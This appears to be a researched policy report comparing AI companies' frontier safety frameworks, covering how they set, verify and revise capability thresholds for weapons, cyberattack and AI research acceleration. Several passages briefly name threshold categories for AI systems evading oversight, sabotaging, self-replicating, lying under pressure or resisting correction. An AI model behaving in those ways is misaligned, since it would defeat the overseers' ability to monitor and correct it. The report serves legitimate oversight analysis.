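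The wording probably also affected the answers. Three of the five statements in the table contained the word "solely", which makes a proposal easier to reject. The researchers did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledge that the survey may have implied that they were. The averages are a reasonable guide to which options these experts preferred, but AI experts in general might vote quite differently.

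The survey had no question about the Seoul arrangement itself, which differs slightly from "companies alone" because Commitment II recommends that companies take advice. But the survey treated setting thresholds and giving input as separate matters, and Commitment II offers outsiders only the chance to give input. The experts preferred a panel on which companies would be one of several parties.

The Seoul wording leaves the decision to each company, the approach the experts rejected most firmly. A company could move towards a middle position by seeking outside advice and acting on it, but it has not promised to do either. The day after the companies signed, ministers set out to develop shared thresholds, as the UK Government announced. Together, the two agreements came closer to "companies now, governments later", which the experts liked only a little better.

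## How different are the thresholds the companies set?

Of the twelve companies whose safety frameworks METR compared, Cohere, Naver and Nvidia set no capability thresholds. The nine that did were Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Several other signatories had not published a framework.

The nine sets of thresholds cover different dangers, and their wording varies even where they cover the same one. Two companies with the same model and test results could therefore reach different decisions.

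### Frameworks without capability thresholds

A company without capability thresholds may still limit itself in other ways. Naver lists loss of control and misuse, such as biochemical weapons, among its risks and has conditions for halting a release. Nvidia judges risk from a model's capabilities, its intended use and how autonomously it acts, and has conditions for halting development. Of the twelve companies in METR's comparison, only Cohere has neither capability thresholds nor conditions for halting release or development.

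Cohere also focuses on different risks. Its framework covers malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code and answers that lead to illegal discrimination. METR does not list biological weapons or loss of control among the risks Cohere covers. It describes Cohere as emphasising the risks of particular domains rather than focusing solely on catastrophe.

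This choice has some advantages. All four of Cohere's examples already happen, so the company can look for them in its current models. Cohere also takes discrimination seriously, which Raman and colleagues wanted more companies to do. But its framework sets no threshold at which a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would require stronger protection. Nvidia avoided this tradeoff by covering large-scale discrimination as well as weapons and cyberattacks.

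### Which dangers the thresholds cover

Most of the other companies agree on the main dangers. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum saw an emerging consensus on three: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously in dangerous ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that most frameworks focus on these three and a minority add discrimination or child sexual exploitation.

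The table below shows which dangers each of the nine companies has a threshold for. The entries for four companies come from Anthropic's policy of July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The entries for the other five follow METR's comparison.

| Company | Weapons | Cyberattack | Autonomy and AI research |
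|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Automated AI research |
| Anthropic | Chemical, biological | No | Automated research; sabotage by AI systems |
| G42 | Biological | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Automated AI research; ability to evade oversight |
| Magic | Biological | Yes | Automated AI research; self-replication |
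| Meta | Chemical, biological | Yes | Loss of control |
| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Yes | Advanced autonomy |
| OpenAI | Chemical, biological | Yes | AI that improves itself |
| xAI | Chemical, biological | No | Dishonest answers, as a sign of possible loss of control |

All nine companies have a threshold for biological weapons, the strongest agreement in the table. Only three include nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI calls these a research category, meaning it studies the danger but has not set a threshold. Only Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it describes as exploratory. OpenAI had a persuasion category in 2023, but it announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion outside the framework, for example by restricting the use of its tools in political campaigns.

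Three companies have changed what their policies cover since METR's comparison. Meta, which used to treat automated AI research only as something that might make its models more dangerous in other ways, has added a section on loss of control. Google DeepMind has introduced a second, lower threshold for weapons. Anthropic's policy covered radiological and nuclear weapons in 2025 but no longer has a threshold for them.

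The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Microsoft had issued a new version in February. All six were already among METR's nine, so their revisions changed which dangers the thresholds cover but not how many companies have them.

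Some of the new coverage is in separate documents that the companies wrote to comply with the law, so the voluntary frameworks alone understate what some companies track. Anthropic has no cyber threshold in its voluntary policy, but its compliance framework for California's AI law grades models in tiers for cyberattacks and for all four kinds of weapon. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a tier for harmful manipulation, which the company removed from its voluntary framework. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

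Thresholds for the same risk can also require very different levels of capability. For automated AI research, OpenAI's first threshold is a model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. Google DeepMind has a threshold for a model that can do all the work of any one of its AI research teams at a similar cost. Anthropic's is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automation. Amazon's threshold, which AI could reach well after OpenAI's first, is a model that can fully automate the research, development and deployment of dangerous frontier models.

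### One model and seven weapons thresholds

A hypothetical example shows how the wording works. Suppose people with a science degree and one introductory biology course want to make and use a known biological weapon that could start a deadly epidemic. One in fifty would succeed using search engines and textbooks, compared with one in five using an AI model's help.

The table shows how seven companies' thresholds apply to this model before any safeguards. The wording for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and G42 is as METR quoted it in December 2025. Microsoft and Meta have since revised their frameworks, though Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) still tracks "significant capability uplift" towards these weapons.

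| Company | Does the model cross a threshold? | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, the lower of two | Skill: "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree. Scale: "serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| OpenAI | Yes, High, the lower of two | Skill: "basic relevant technical background". Baseline: the tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | It depends on the expected harm: the upper threshold if severe, the lower one if only significant | Scale: "additional expected harm at severe scale". Baseline: a world without generative AI |
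| Microsoft | Yes, High, the third of four levels | Skill: "medium-skilled", such as someone with a science education |
| Meta | Yes, moderate or high, depending on the uplift; critical only if the model is what makes the attack possible | Baseline: "uniquely enable" |
| Amazon | No | Reliability: "reliably produce and deploy". Baseline: publicly available research and tools |
| G42 | Yes, its only level | Skill: "only introductory biology experience" |

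Five of the seven companies would find that the model had crossed a threshold, whatever they assumed about the wider world. Google DeepMind would first have to estimate the harm. Amazon would not have to act on its threshold yet, because a person who fails four times out of five cannot "reliably" make a weapon. If four in five attempts succeeded, the model would cross Amazon's threshold too.

These companies have the same sort of person in mind, so differences in how they describe the person's skill affect their thresholds less than one might expect. Most describe someone with some scientific education but no expertise in weapons. Google DeepMind refers to "low to medium resourced actors", which is about money and equipment as much as education. Anterola and colleagues think this phrase implies a similar level of expertise, and found that the lower thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google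 DeepMind mean roughly the same thing.

Microsoft's scale depends more on the user's skill. Microsoft would rate the model critical instead of high if it significantly lowered the barriers for a "low-skilled" person, and medium if it gave someone with a doctorate some help, but only with a known weapon. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold that describes an expert who gets help with a known weapon.

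The baseline matters more. Suppose a rival has already released a free model that gives the same help, so the imagined model adds little to what anyone can get elsewhere. This does not affect OpenAI's threshold, which compares the model with the tools of 2021, or Google DeepMind's, which compares it with a world without generative AI. Amazon counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Its framework gives internet search as an example of such a tool, but a free AI model would seem to qualify too. If so, Amazon's threshold rises whenever a rival releases a more dangerous model.

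Google DeepMind uses a fixed baseline to determine whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it may consider what other public models can do when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough for release. If a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected, Google DeepMind may conclude that releasing its own model adds little risk.

The companies also differ in how much harm their thresholds require. If the weapon could kill hundreds of people in one place but could not spread, the model would still cross the thresholds of OpenAI, Microsoft and G42, which specify no minimum number of deaths. It would probably not cross Anthropic's, because Anthropic now uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of the world. At Google DeepMind, it would most likely cross only the lower threshold, which the company added in April 2026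 for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm.

Meta uses another division, associating people of low or moderate skill with "medium-impact" weapons and highly skilled people with "high-impact" ones. A science graduate who could start an epidemic fits neither description exactly, though Meta could hardly treat this case as medium-impact. Its scenarios also describe "small cells" of attackers rather than one person.

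xAI's threshold cannot be applied to the imagined model at all without more information. In the version that METR compared, xAI would release a model if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model that knew how to make the weapon but nearly always refused to explain would pass. xAI thus set a limit on what remains after safeguards, while the seven companies in the table start from what the model could do without them.

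The companies have applied their thresholds to real models, with different results. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower weapons threshold in May 2025, as a precaution. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5 met its High threshold, but treated the model as High anyway. In November 2025 Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its only weapons threshold at the time. This contrast is what one would expect if Google DeepMind's threshold, which requires extra harm "at severe scale", were harder to reach, but the companies were judging different models, so it does not prove that the wording made the difference.

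### Thresholds for cyberattack

The companies agree less about cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can remove the bottlenecks that limit large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Google DeepMind's only cyber threshold depends on the resulting harm, and a model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

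A model could quite easily cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Suppose tests show that a model can break into a well-defended company network without human help. That ability alone would meet OpenAI's threshold. Google DeepMind would also have to consider how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much more damage they would do than without generative AI. If defenders could use the same model to find and repair weaknesses first, the extra harm might be modest. Google DeepMind expects automated defence to help, and gives this as one reason for not recommending even stronger protection of such a model's weights.

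Neither approach is clearly stricter. OpenAI can act as soon as it has a test result, but might restrict a model that helps defenders more than attackers. Google DeepMind's threshold is closer to what people fear, but it relies on forecasts of how criminals and defenders will behave, and a company that wants to release a model has some room to choose forecasts that support doing so.

Other companies draw the line in yet other places:

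- G42 includes automated attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" if they could cause critical damage, so its threshold does not depend on how well the target is defended.
- Amazon's threshold requires a model to help a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.
- Magic has a threshold for cutting an expert attacker's costs to a tenth or less, whether in finding unknown software flaws or in breaking into critical infrastructure.
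- Meta's older framework included large-scale fraud, in which a model runs a long confidence trick from the first message to the transfer of money, much more cheaply than criminals could buy the same service.

A model that was excellent at fraud but poor at breaking into computers might therefore have concerned only Meta among the companies on this list.

The companies differ most in whether they have a cyber threshold. In 2025 Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability that needed investigation and said it would decide later whether to set a threshold. It dropped the category from its voluntary policy in February 2026, and the policy's July version has no cyber threshold either. xAI relied on its models' ordinary refusals because outside tests had found the models less able than a human professional.

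Two models from April 2026 show the effect. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six of ten. OpenAI classified its model as High, added safeguards and set up a restricted-access programme for trusted users. Anthropic's voluntary policy had no cyber threshold, so it did not oblige the company to respond to this capability. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, and its compliance framework does cover cyberattacks.

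OpenAI also has a higher cyber threshold, Critical, for a model that can attack many well-defended critical systems without human help. Anterola and colleagues found no equivalent at Google DeepMind or Anthropic. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began to monitor the model's actions during training and testing. Google DeepMind's framework requires the company to protect the weights of a model that crosses its cyber threshold, but requires safeguards against misuse only when the company releases the model to outsiders.

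### Differences of wording and of substance

Some of the differences between the thresholds are only in wording. The companies describe the help a model gives as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and none of them attaches a number to these words. There is no good reason to think that Amazon's "material uplift" is larger or smaller than Microsoft's "meaningful uplift".

The names of the levels are more misleading. Amazon and Google DeepMind use "critical" for help that a non-expert might get with a known weapon. OpenAI calls that level High and reserves Critical for a model that lets an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or that can make a biological weapon without human help. A statement that a model is below the "critical" level therefore means very little unless the reader knows which company wrote it. The inconsistent names can confuse the public, but they need not change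 what any company does.

Other differences could change a decision, most importantly whether a company has a threshold for the danger at all, what it compares the model with, and whether it requires reliable success or a certain scale of harm. A company that estimates expected harm may also wait longer to act than one that relies on a test result.

The consequences of crossing a threshold vary too. By METR's count, nine of the twelve companies had conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. Amazon and xAI had conditions only for halting a release, and Magic only for halting development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that some frameworks provide for deleting a model's weights, while others provide only for a pause.

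The companies also agree on extreme cases. If the imagined model let almost every science graduate make an epidemic weapon, and no other public tool came close, it would cross at least one threshold at all seven companies in the weapons table. The differences matter most as a model approaches the thresholds, when its help is partial, the evidence is mixed, and a company has the most room to decide either way. Good practices are also scattered across the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) estimated that a company that adopted the best of what its peers already do would score 54%, three times the median.

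### How much of this the Seoul text allowed

The Seoul text allowed almost all of this variety. Under its footnote, a threshold can be a list of abilities (OpenAI), a level of expected harm (Google DeepMind), a set of scenarios (Meta) or a limit on answers (xAI). The text also allowed Anthropic to leave out cyberattacks and G42 to leave out automated AI research.

The three frameworks without capability thresholds are harder to judge. These companies could have stated a limit on risk instead, but a list of risks and safeguards alone is not enough, because it does not identify the point at which a risk becomes intolerable. On METR's description, Cohere comes closest to falling short of Commitment II, since its framework also had no conditions for stopping release or development.

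The commitments clearly required signatories to publish at least some thresholds. The signatories that still had no safety framework in December 2025 had missed the Paris deadline by ten months.

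## Can an outsider tell when a threshold has been crossed?

A published threshold helps outsiders only if they can tell when a model has crossed it. Under the footnote to Commitment II, it "should be possible to assess" whether a breach has happened. The company can always decide this because it determines what counts as a breach. Journalists, regulators and rivals have to rely on what the company publishes, and for most company thresholds that isn't enough to tell whether a model has crossed them.

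### From wording to verdict

To check a company's verdict, an outsider needs to know:

1. what the words of the threshold mean
2. which tests the company uses to decide whether a model fits them
3. what result on those tests counts as crossing
4. how the company weighed the results against other evidence before it decided.

The first difficulty with OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons is its wording. A model crosses the threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021. Suppose novices in a trial complete 10% of the laboratory steps correctly without the model and 15% with it. Under this wording, a reader could call the result a meaningful improvement of 50% or a trivial one of five percentage points.

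The choice of tests leaves more room for disagreement. According to METR, Anthropic's assessment of Claude 3.7 Sonnet included trials of how much the model helped novices, tests of how well it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A model might do very well on the questions but give novices little help in a trial. An outsider who does not know which result matters most to the company cannot predict what the company will conclude.

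OpenAI described versions of its deep research model, before safeguards, as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A reader can tell from this that the model was close to the threshold, but not what score would have put it over.

Outsiders can't easily use their own tests to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Most capability thresholds describe what a model can do without safeguards, but the public gets the model with safeguards on. If the model refuses a question about a virus, a tester can't tell whether it is unable to answer or the safeguards blocked the answer. Only the company can test the model without safeguards, unless it gives someone else access or publishes the weights.

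"Meaningful" and "significant" don't specify how much help is too much, but a company could do so by publishing a number. "Severe" is harder to define when it describes expected harm, as it does at Google DeepMind, because people who agree on a number of deaths could still disagree about the forecasts behind the estimate.

Some thresholds are fairly easy to check even though they contain no number. In one of its older scenarios, Meta described a model that could break into a fully patched corporate network protected by multi-factor authentication, from start to finish and without human help. An outside expert with access to the model could build such a network and test whether the model can break into it.

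An outsider can learn little from a precise score if the company can change the test. Anthropic's 2023 threshold for autonomous models was success at half of a set of tasks. Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had replaced the placeholder tasks named in the policy with ones it thought gave a better assessment, but had not updated the policy.

### How twelve frameworks scored

The fullest attempt to measure these gaps comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025, revised March 2026), scored the twelve published safety frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria come from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Each of these four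 areas counts for a quarter of the total score.

A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention it and 100% if it leaves almost no room for improvement. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

Risk analysis and evaluation is the area that matters most to someone checking a threshold. It covers how much risk a company will accept, how it sets its thresholds and what it measures against them.

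| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 17% |

In the revised study, a company that adopted all its peers' best practices would score 51% overall, rather than the 54% given above, and only 28% on risk analysis. Companies could therefore improve their governance considerably by adopting one another's practices, but they would find few good practices to adopt for risk analysis.

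Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk it is willing to accept. None states its tolerance as a probability and a severity, such as a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 1,000 deaths. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition. A threshold is supposed to keep risk below the company's tolerance. If nobody knows the tolerance, an outsider might be able to tell that a model has crossed a threshold, but not whether the threshold was set at the right level.

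The companies' final decisions are also hard to follow. Most frameworks qualify serious steps, like pausing development, with phrases such as "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who decides. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might confirm that a decision followed the rules.

A few companies are more specific. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI also uses numbers of deaths and sums of money. The figures describe how severe a disaster would be, but a reader still can't tell how likely it would have to be before the company stopped.

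OpenAI comes closest to a measurable threshold for AI that improves itself. One sign that a model has reached the Critical level is that OpenAI can make a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. OpenAI has specified a quantity and a baseline, though it would still have to decide what counts as a generation.

The SaferAI scores have limits, most of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They are based on documents, which may not reflect how careful a company is in practice. xAI, for example, had committed in its framework to share test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. The scores also measure whether a process exists, not how good it is, so a company could earn credit for thresholds that are far too high to catch a dangerous model.

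Scoring also takes judgement. One researcher gave the initial scores in three areas, another gave them for governance, and two more reviewed the results. Other raters use different criteria and reach different results. AI Lab Watch, which looks beyond the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. That is a reason to be cautious about G42's rank, but it hardly affects the finding on risk tolerance, where every company did badly, including G42.

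The totals are low partly because the comparison is with industries that have had decades of practice. They are better evidence of what companies have written down than of how safe their models are, but an outsider checking a threshold has to start from those written commitments.

### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress looks easier to check than most. Either a model able to replace the company's whole research staff or a doubling of the pace of AI progress would meet it. The dispute in 2026 was about the doubling.

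In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. If more computing power and better algorithms normally multiply the effective scale of training by nine each year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81 in one year, an increase that would normally take two. Doubling each researcher's productivity might not be enough, because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

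The first version of this wording, from February 2026, referred to compressing two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace.

Even now, the number comes with conditions that require judgement. Anthropic has to "observe or expect" the doubling. The new pace must be twice what the company would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

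Anthropic had already struggled with an earlier version of the threshold. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that version, but admitted that this judgment required assessments "more subjective than we would like". On the forum LessWrong, *wunan's shortform* quoted a thread complaining that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. Once models score near the maximum on a test, it can no longer show how much they are improving.

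In May, METR (2026) judged that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty people have in judging the models' effects. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the report also relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

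### What happened in autumn 2026

In the public version of its next risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but put the speedup at less than twofold. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

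In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

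METR published a broader assessment on the same day. Anthropic had invited METR's researchers to examine internal data and interview staff over about eleven weeks, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR does not accept payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures behind this estimate. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps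 80% of the current acceleration, but called this judgement very uncertain.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would help rivals do the same. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least knew how much evidence they were missing.

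Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. On 2 November it warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall pace and the models it expected to build, not on the performance of existing models.

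The last two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the company's research. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. An outsider who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed that Anthropic had met one of its most important thresholds.

### What an outsider could have established alone

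Without METR or the prospectus, an outsider would have had only the wording of the threshold and the scores of released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks those scores could support the view that progress jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The evidence changed when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models. Data from other companies would not have settled the question either. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models or because it tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

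An outsider would have had even less evidence about the other conditions. Separating the effect of automation from that of extra staff and computing power requires knowing how many people work on each problem, how much computing power they use and what they delegate to AI. METR examined records of these details.

The day after METR published its conclusions, Cotra (2026) compared them with Anthropic's policy in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and judged that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had not joined the project or seen the unredacted report. So someone without inside data could apply the threshold, but only by trusting people who had examined that data.

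Nobody outside Anthropic could have checked the grounds it eventually gave. A claim about what future models will do rests on forecasts, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts along with other evidence. In the prospectus, Anthropic did not specify which models it meant, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

Acting on expectations is safer because benchmark scores reveal a faster pace only after the company has done the research that caused it. Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened. If it had waited for conclusive scores, it might have acted too late. But the word "expect" also makes the threshold much harder for outsiders to check.

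METR's staff saw the data and still could not say for certain whether the July models had crossed the threshold. Much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Full publication would have let more people debate the answer, but they might still have disagreed.

### Are vague thresholds more honest?

Some companies defend thresholds without numbers. In the framework METR compared, Microsoft says qualitative thresholds offer "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while understanding of AI risk is still developing. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and it prefers that a developer make a strong overall argument for safety.

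This defence has some force, because a number that nobody can measure gives false reassurance. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to give warning before a model became dangerous, with a margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. The company later admitted that it could not predict such a margin with confidence and had relied on rough predictions. Anyone who trusted the sixfold figure would have thought the tests more precise than they were.

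But exact terms also make failures visible. In the same review, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The delay probably did no harm, but it clearly breached the policy. Nobody could have identified a breach if the policy had required tests "as appropriate".

Immature measurement does not excuse all of the vagueness. A company that cannot commit to a lasting numerical threshold could still name its tests and a provisional passing score before it examines each model, then explain afterwards why it followed or departed from the result. It could also describe a scenario as concrete as Meta's one about a corporate network. Companies could have earned credit on one of SaferAI's risk tolerance criteria without inventing figures, because it allows a purely qualitative answer, such as a scenario.

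Anthropic concedes that under a flexible approach, one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether their arguments are good enough. METR had enough access in autumn 2026 to do part of that job. It could tell the public that Anthropic's research had accelerated and that the August report had understated this. But METR had no power to decide whether Anthropic had met the threshold, and Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence anyone else could see.

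## Can a company move its own thresholds?

A company that signed the Seoul commitments may raise or lower its thresholds at any time, without giving advance notice or asking permission. The text published by the UK Government states that the companies' approaches "may evolve in the future", and the companies promise to explain their reasons "through public updates".

The commitments allow the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII" to evolve. Read literally, that includes Commitment II, which requires thresholds, so a company could argue that even giving up thresholds was an evolution of its approach, as long as it explained why. However, Commitment IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds", which implies that a company should judge a model against a limit it set before it saw the results.

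Anthropic can change the policy that sets its thresholds. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Aircraft manufacturers and nuclear operators, by contrast, cannot revise their own safety limits, because regulators set them.

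### Anthropic's nine versions

Anthropic has kept the most detailed public record of its changes. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers nine versions since September 2023. The table shows the main changes to thresholds. A change is "stricter" if it makes more models cross a threshold and "looser" if it makes fewer cross.

| Version | Change | Effect | Reason Anthropic gave |
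|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Early signs of self-replication lead to more testing, not automatically to stronger safeguards | Looser | The original level did not call for those safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that significantly advance AI development | Stricter | AI progress could outpace safety testing |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stricter | To clarify which capabilities need further safeguards |
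| 3.0, February 2026 | Lower threshold for AI research removed | Looser | Preset capability levels had proved ambiguous |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Nuclear and radiological weapons removed, and cyberattacks no longer under review | Looser | None |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised | Reworded | To match the danger more closely |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI's help with research does not count if overall progress stays steady or slows | Looser | Progress might simply continue at the same pace |

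The missing explanation in version 3.0 matters because the companies promised in Seoul to give reasons. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, suggests that Anthropic may have decided nuclear, radiological and cyber risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe, but this is a guess.

Anthropic had never set a cyber threshold, but in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) it planned to decide on one later and hoped to publish updates about every six months. Version 3.0 dropped that plan two months before tests showed how well Mythos Preview could attack a simulated corporate network.

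Anthropic's lower threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic removed the threshold two weeks after deciding, with some difficulty, that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it.

Anthropic kept the higher threshold for AI research but has reworded it several times. Version 2.2 used a fixed baseline, the rate of progress between 2018 and 2024. Anthropic estimated that over that period computing power grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms were worth another 2.8-fold and improvements after training another threefold. Together these multiplied the effective scale of training by about 35 each year, so two years of progress in one would multiply it by 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000.

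The July 2026 version instead uses the pace of progress without much help from AI as its baseline. The policy does not put a number on that pace, so an outsider cannot tell whether the threshold is now higher or lower than 1,000-fold. It is easier to tell which way July's other change moves the threshold. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but AI tools bring it back to normal, the model has not crossed the threshold, even though AI has doubled progress compared with what would otherwise have happened.

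### xAI's draft and final text

xAI also changed its thresholds substantially, but explained less. xAI's draft *Risk Management Framework* (2025), from February of that year, contained sample limits for a series of tests, written in the form "X% (e.g. 15%)". xAI planned to choose the real tests and numbers within three months. xAI's final *Risk Management Framework* (2025) followed in August, after six months.

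| Test | Sample limit in February | Score quoted for comparison | Limit in August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical virology | 15% | 35.4%, best AI models | None |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 82.2%, GPT-4 | None |
| Correcting laboratory protocols (LAB-Bench) | 50% | 79%, human experts | None |
| Correcting laboratory protocols (BioLP-bench) | 20% | 38.4%, human experts | None |
| Hacking challenges | 30% | 35%, leading AI model | None |
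| Hazardous cyber knowledge | 50% | 55.3%, GPT-4 | None |
| Lying under pressure | 50% | None | 50% |
| Answering restricted biology and chemistry questions | None | None | 5% |

The draft also had sample limits on how much a model could value power, value spreading systems like itself, or resist correction. xAI later dropped all of these limits. It still planned to use most of the misuse tests, but no longer specified what score would be too high.

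xAI's final framework removed the draft's sample limits on dangerous knowledge and skills, but kept a limit on lying and added one on answering restricted questions. This explains why two accounts of the final text seem to conflict. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the loss of thresholds based on test scores the biggest difference from the draft, while METR counts xAI among the companies with thresholds.

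xAI did not loosen any threshold that was in force, because the February numbers were only samples for future models. But the new limit on restricted questions is harder for outsiders to check, because xAI uses an internal set of questions where the draft relied on published tests.

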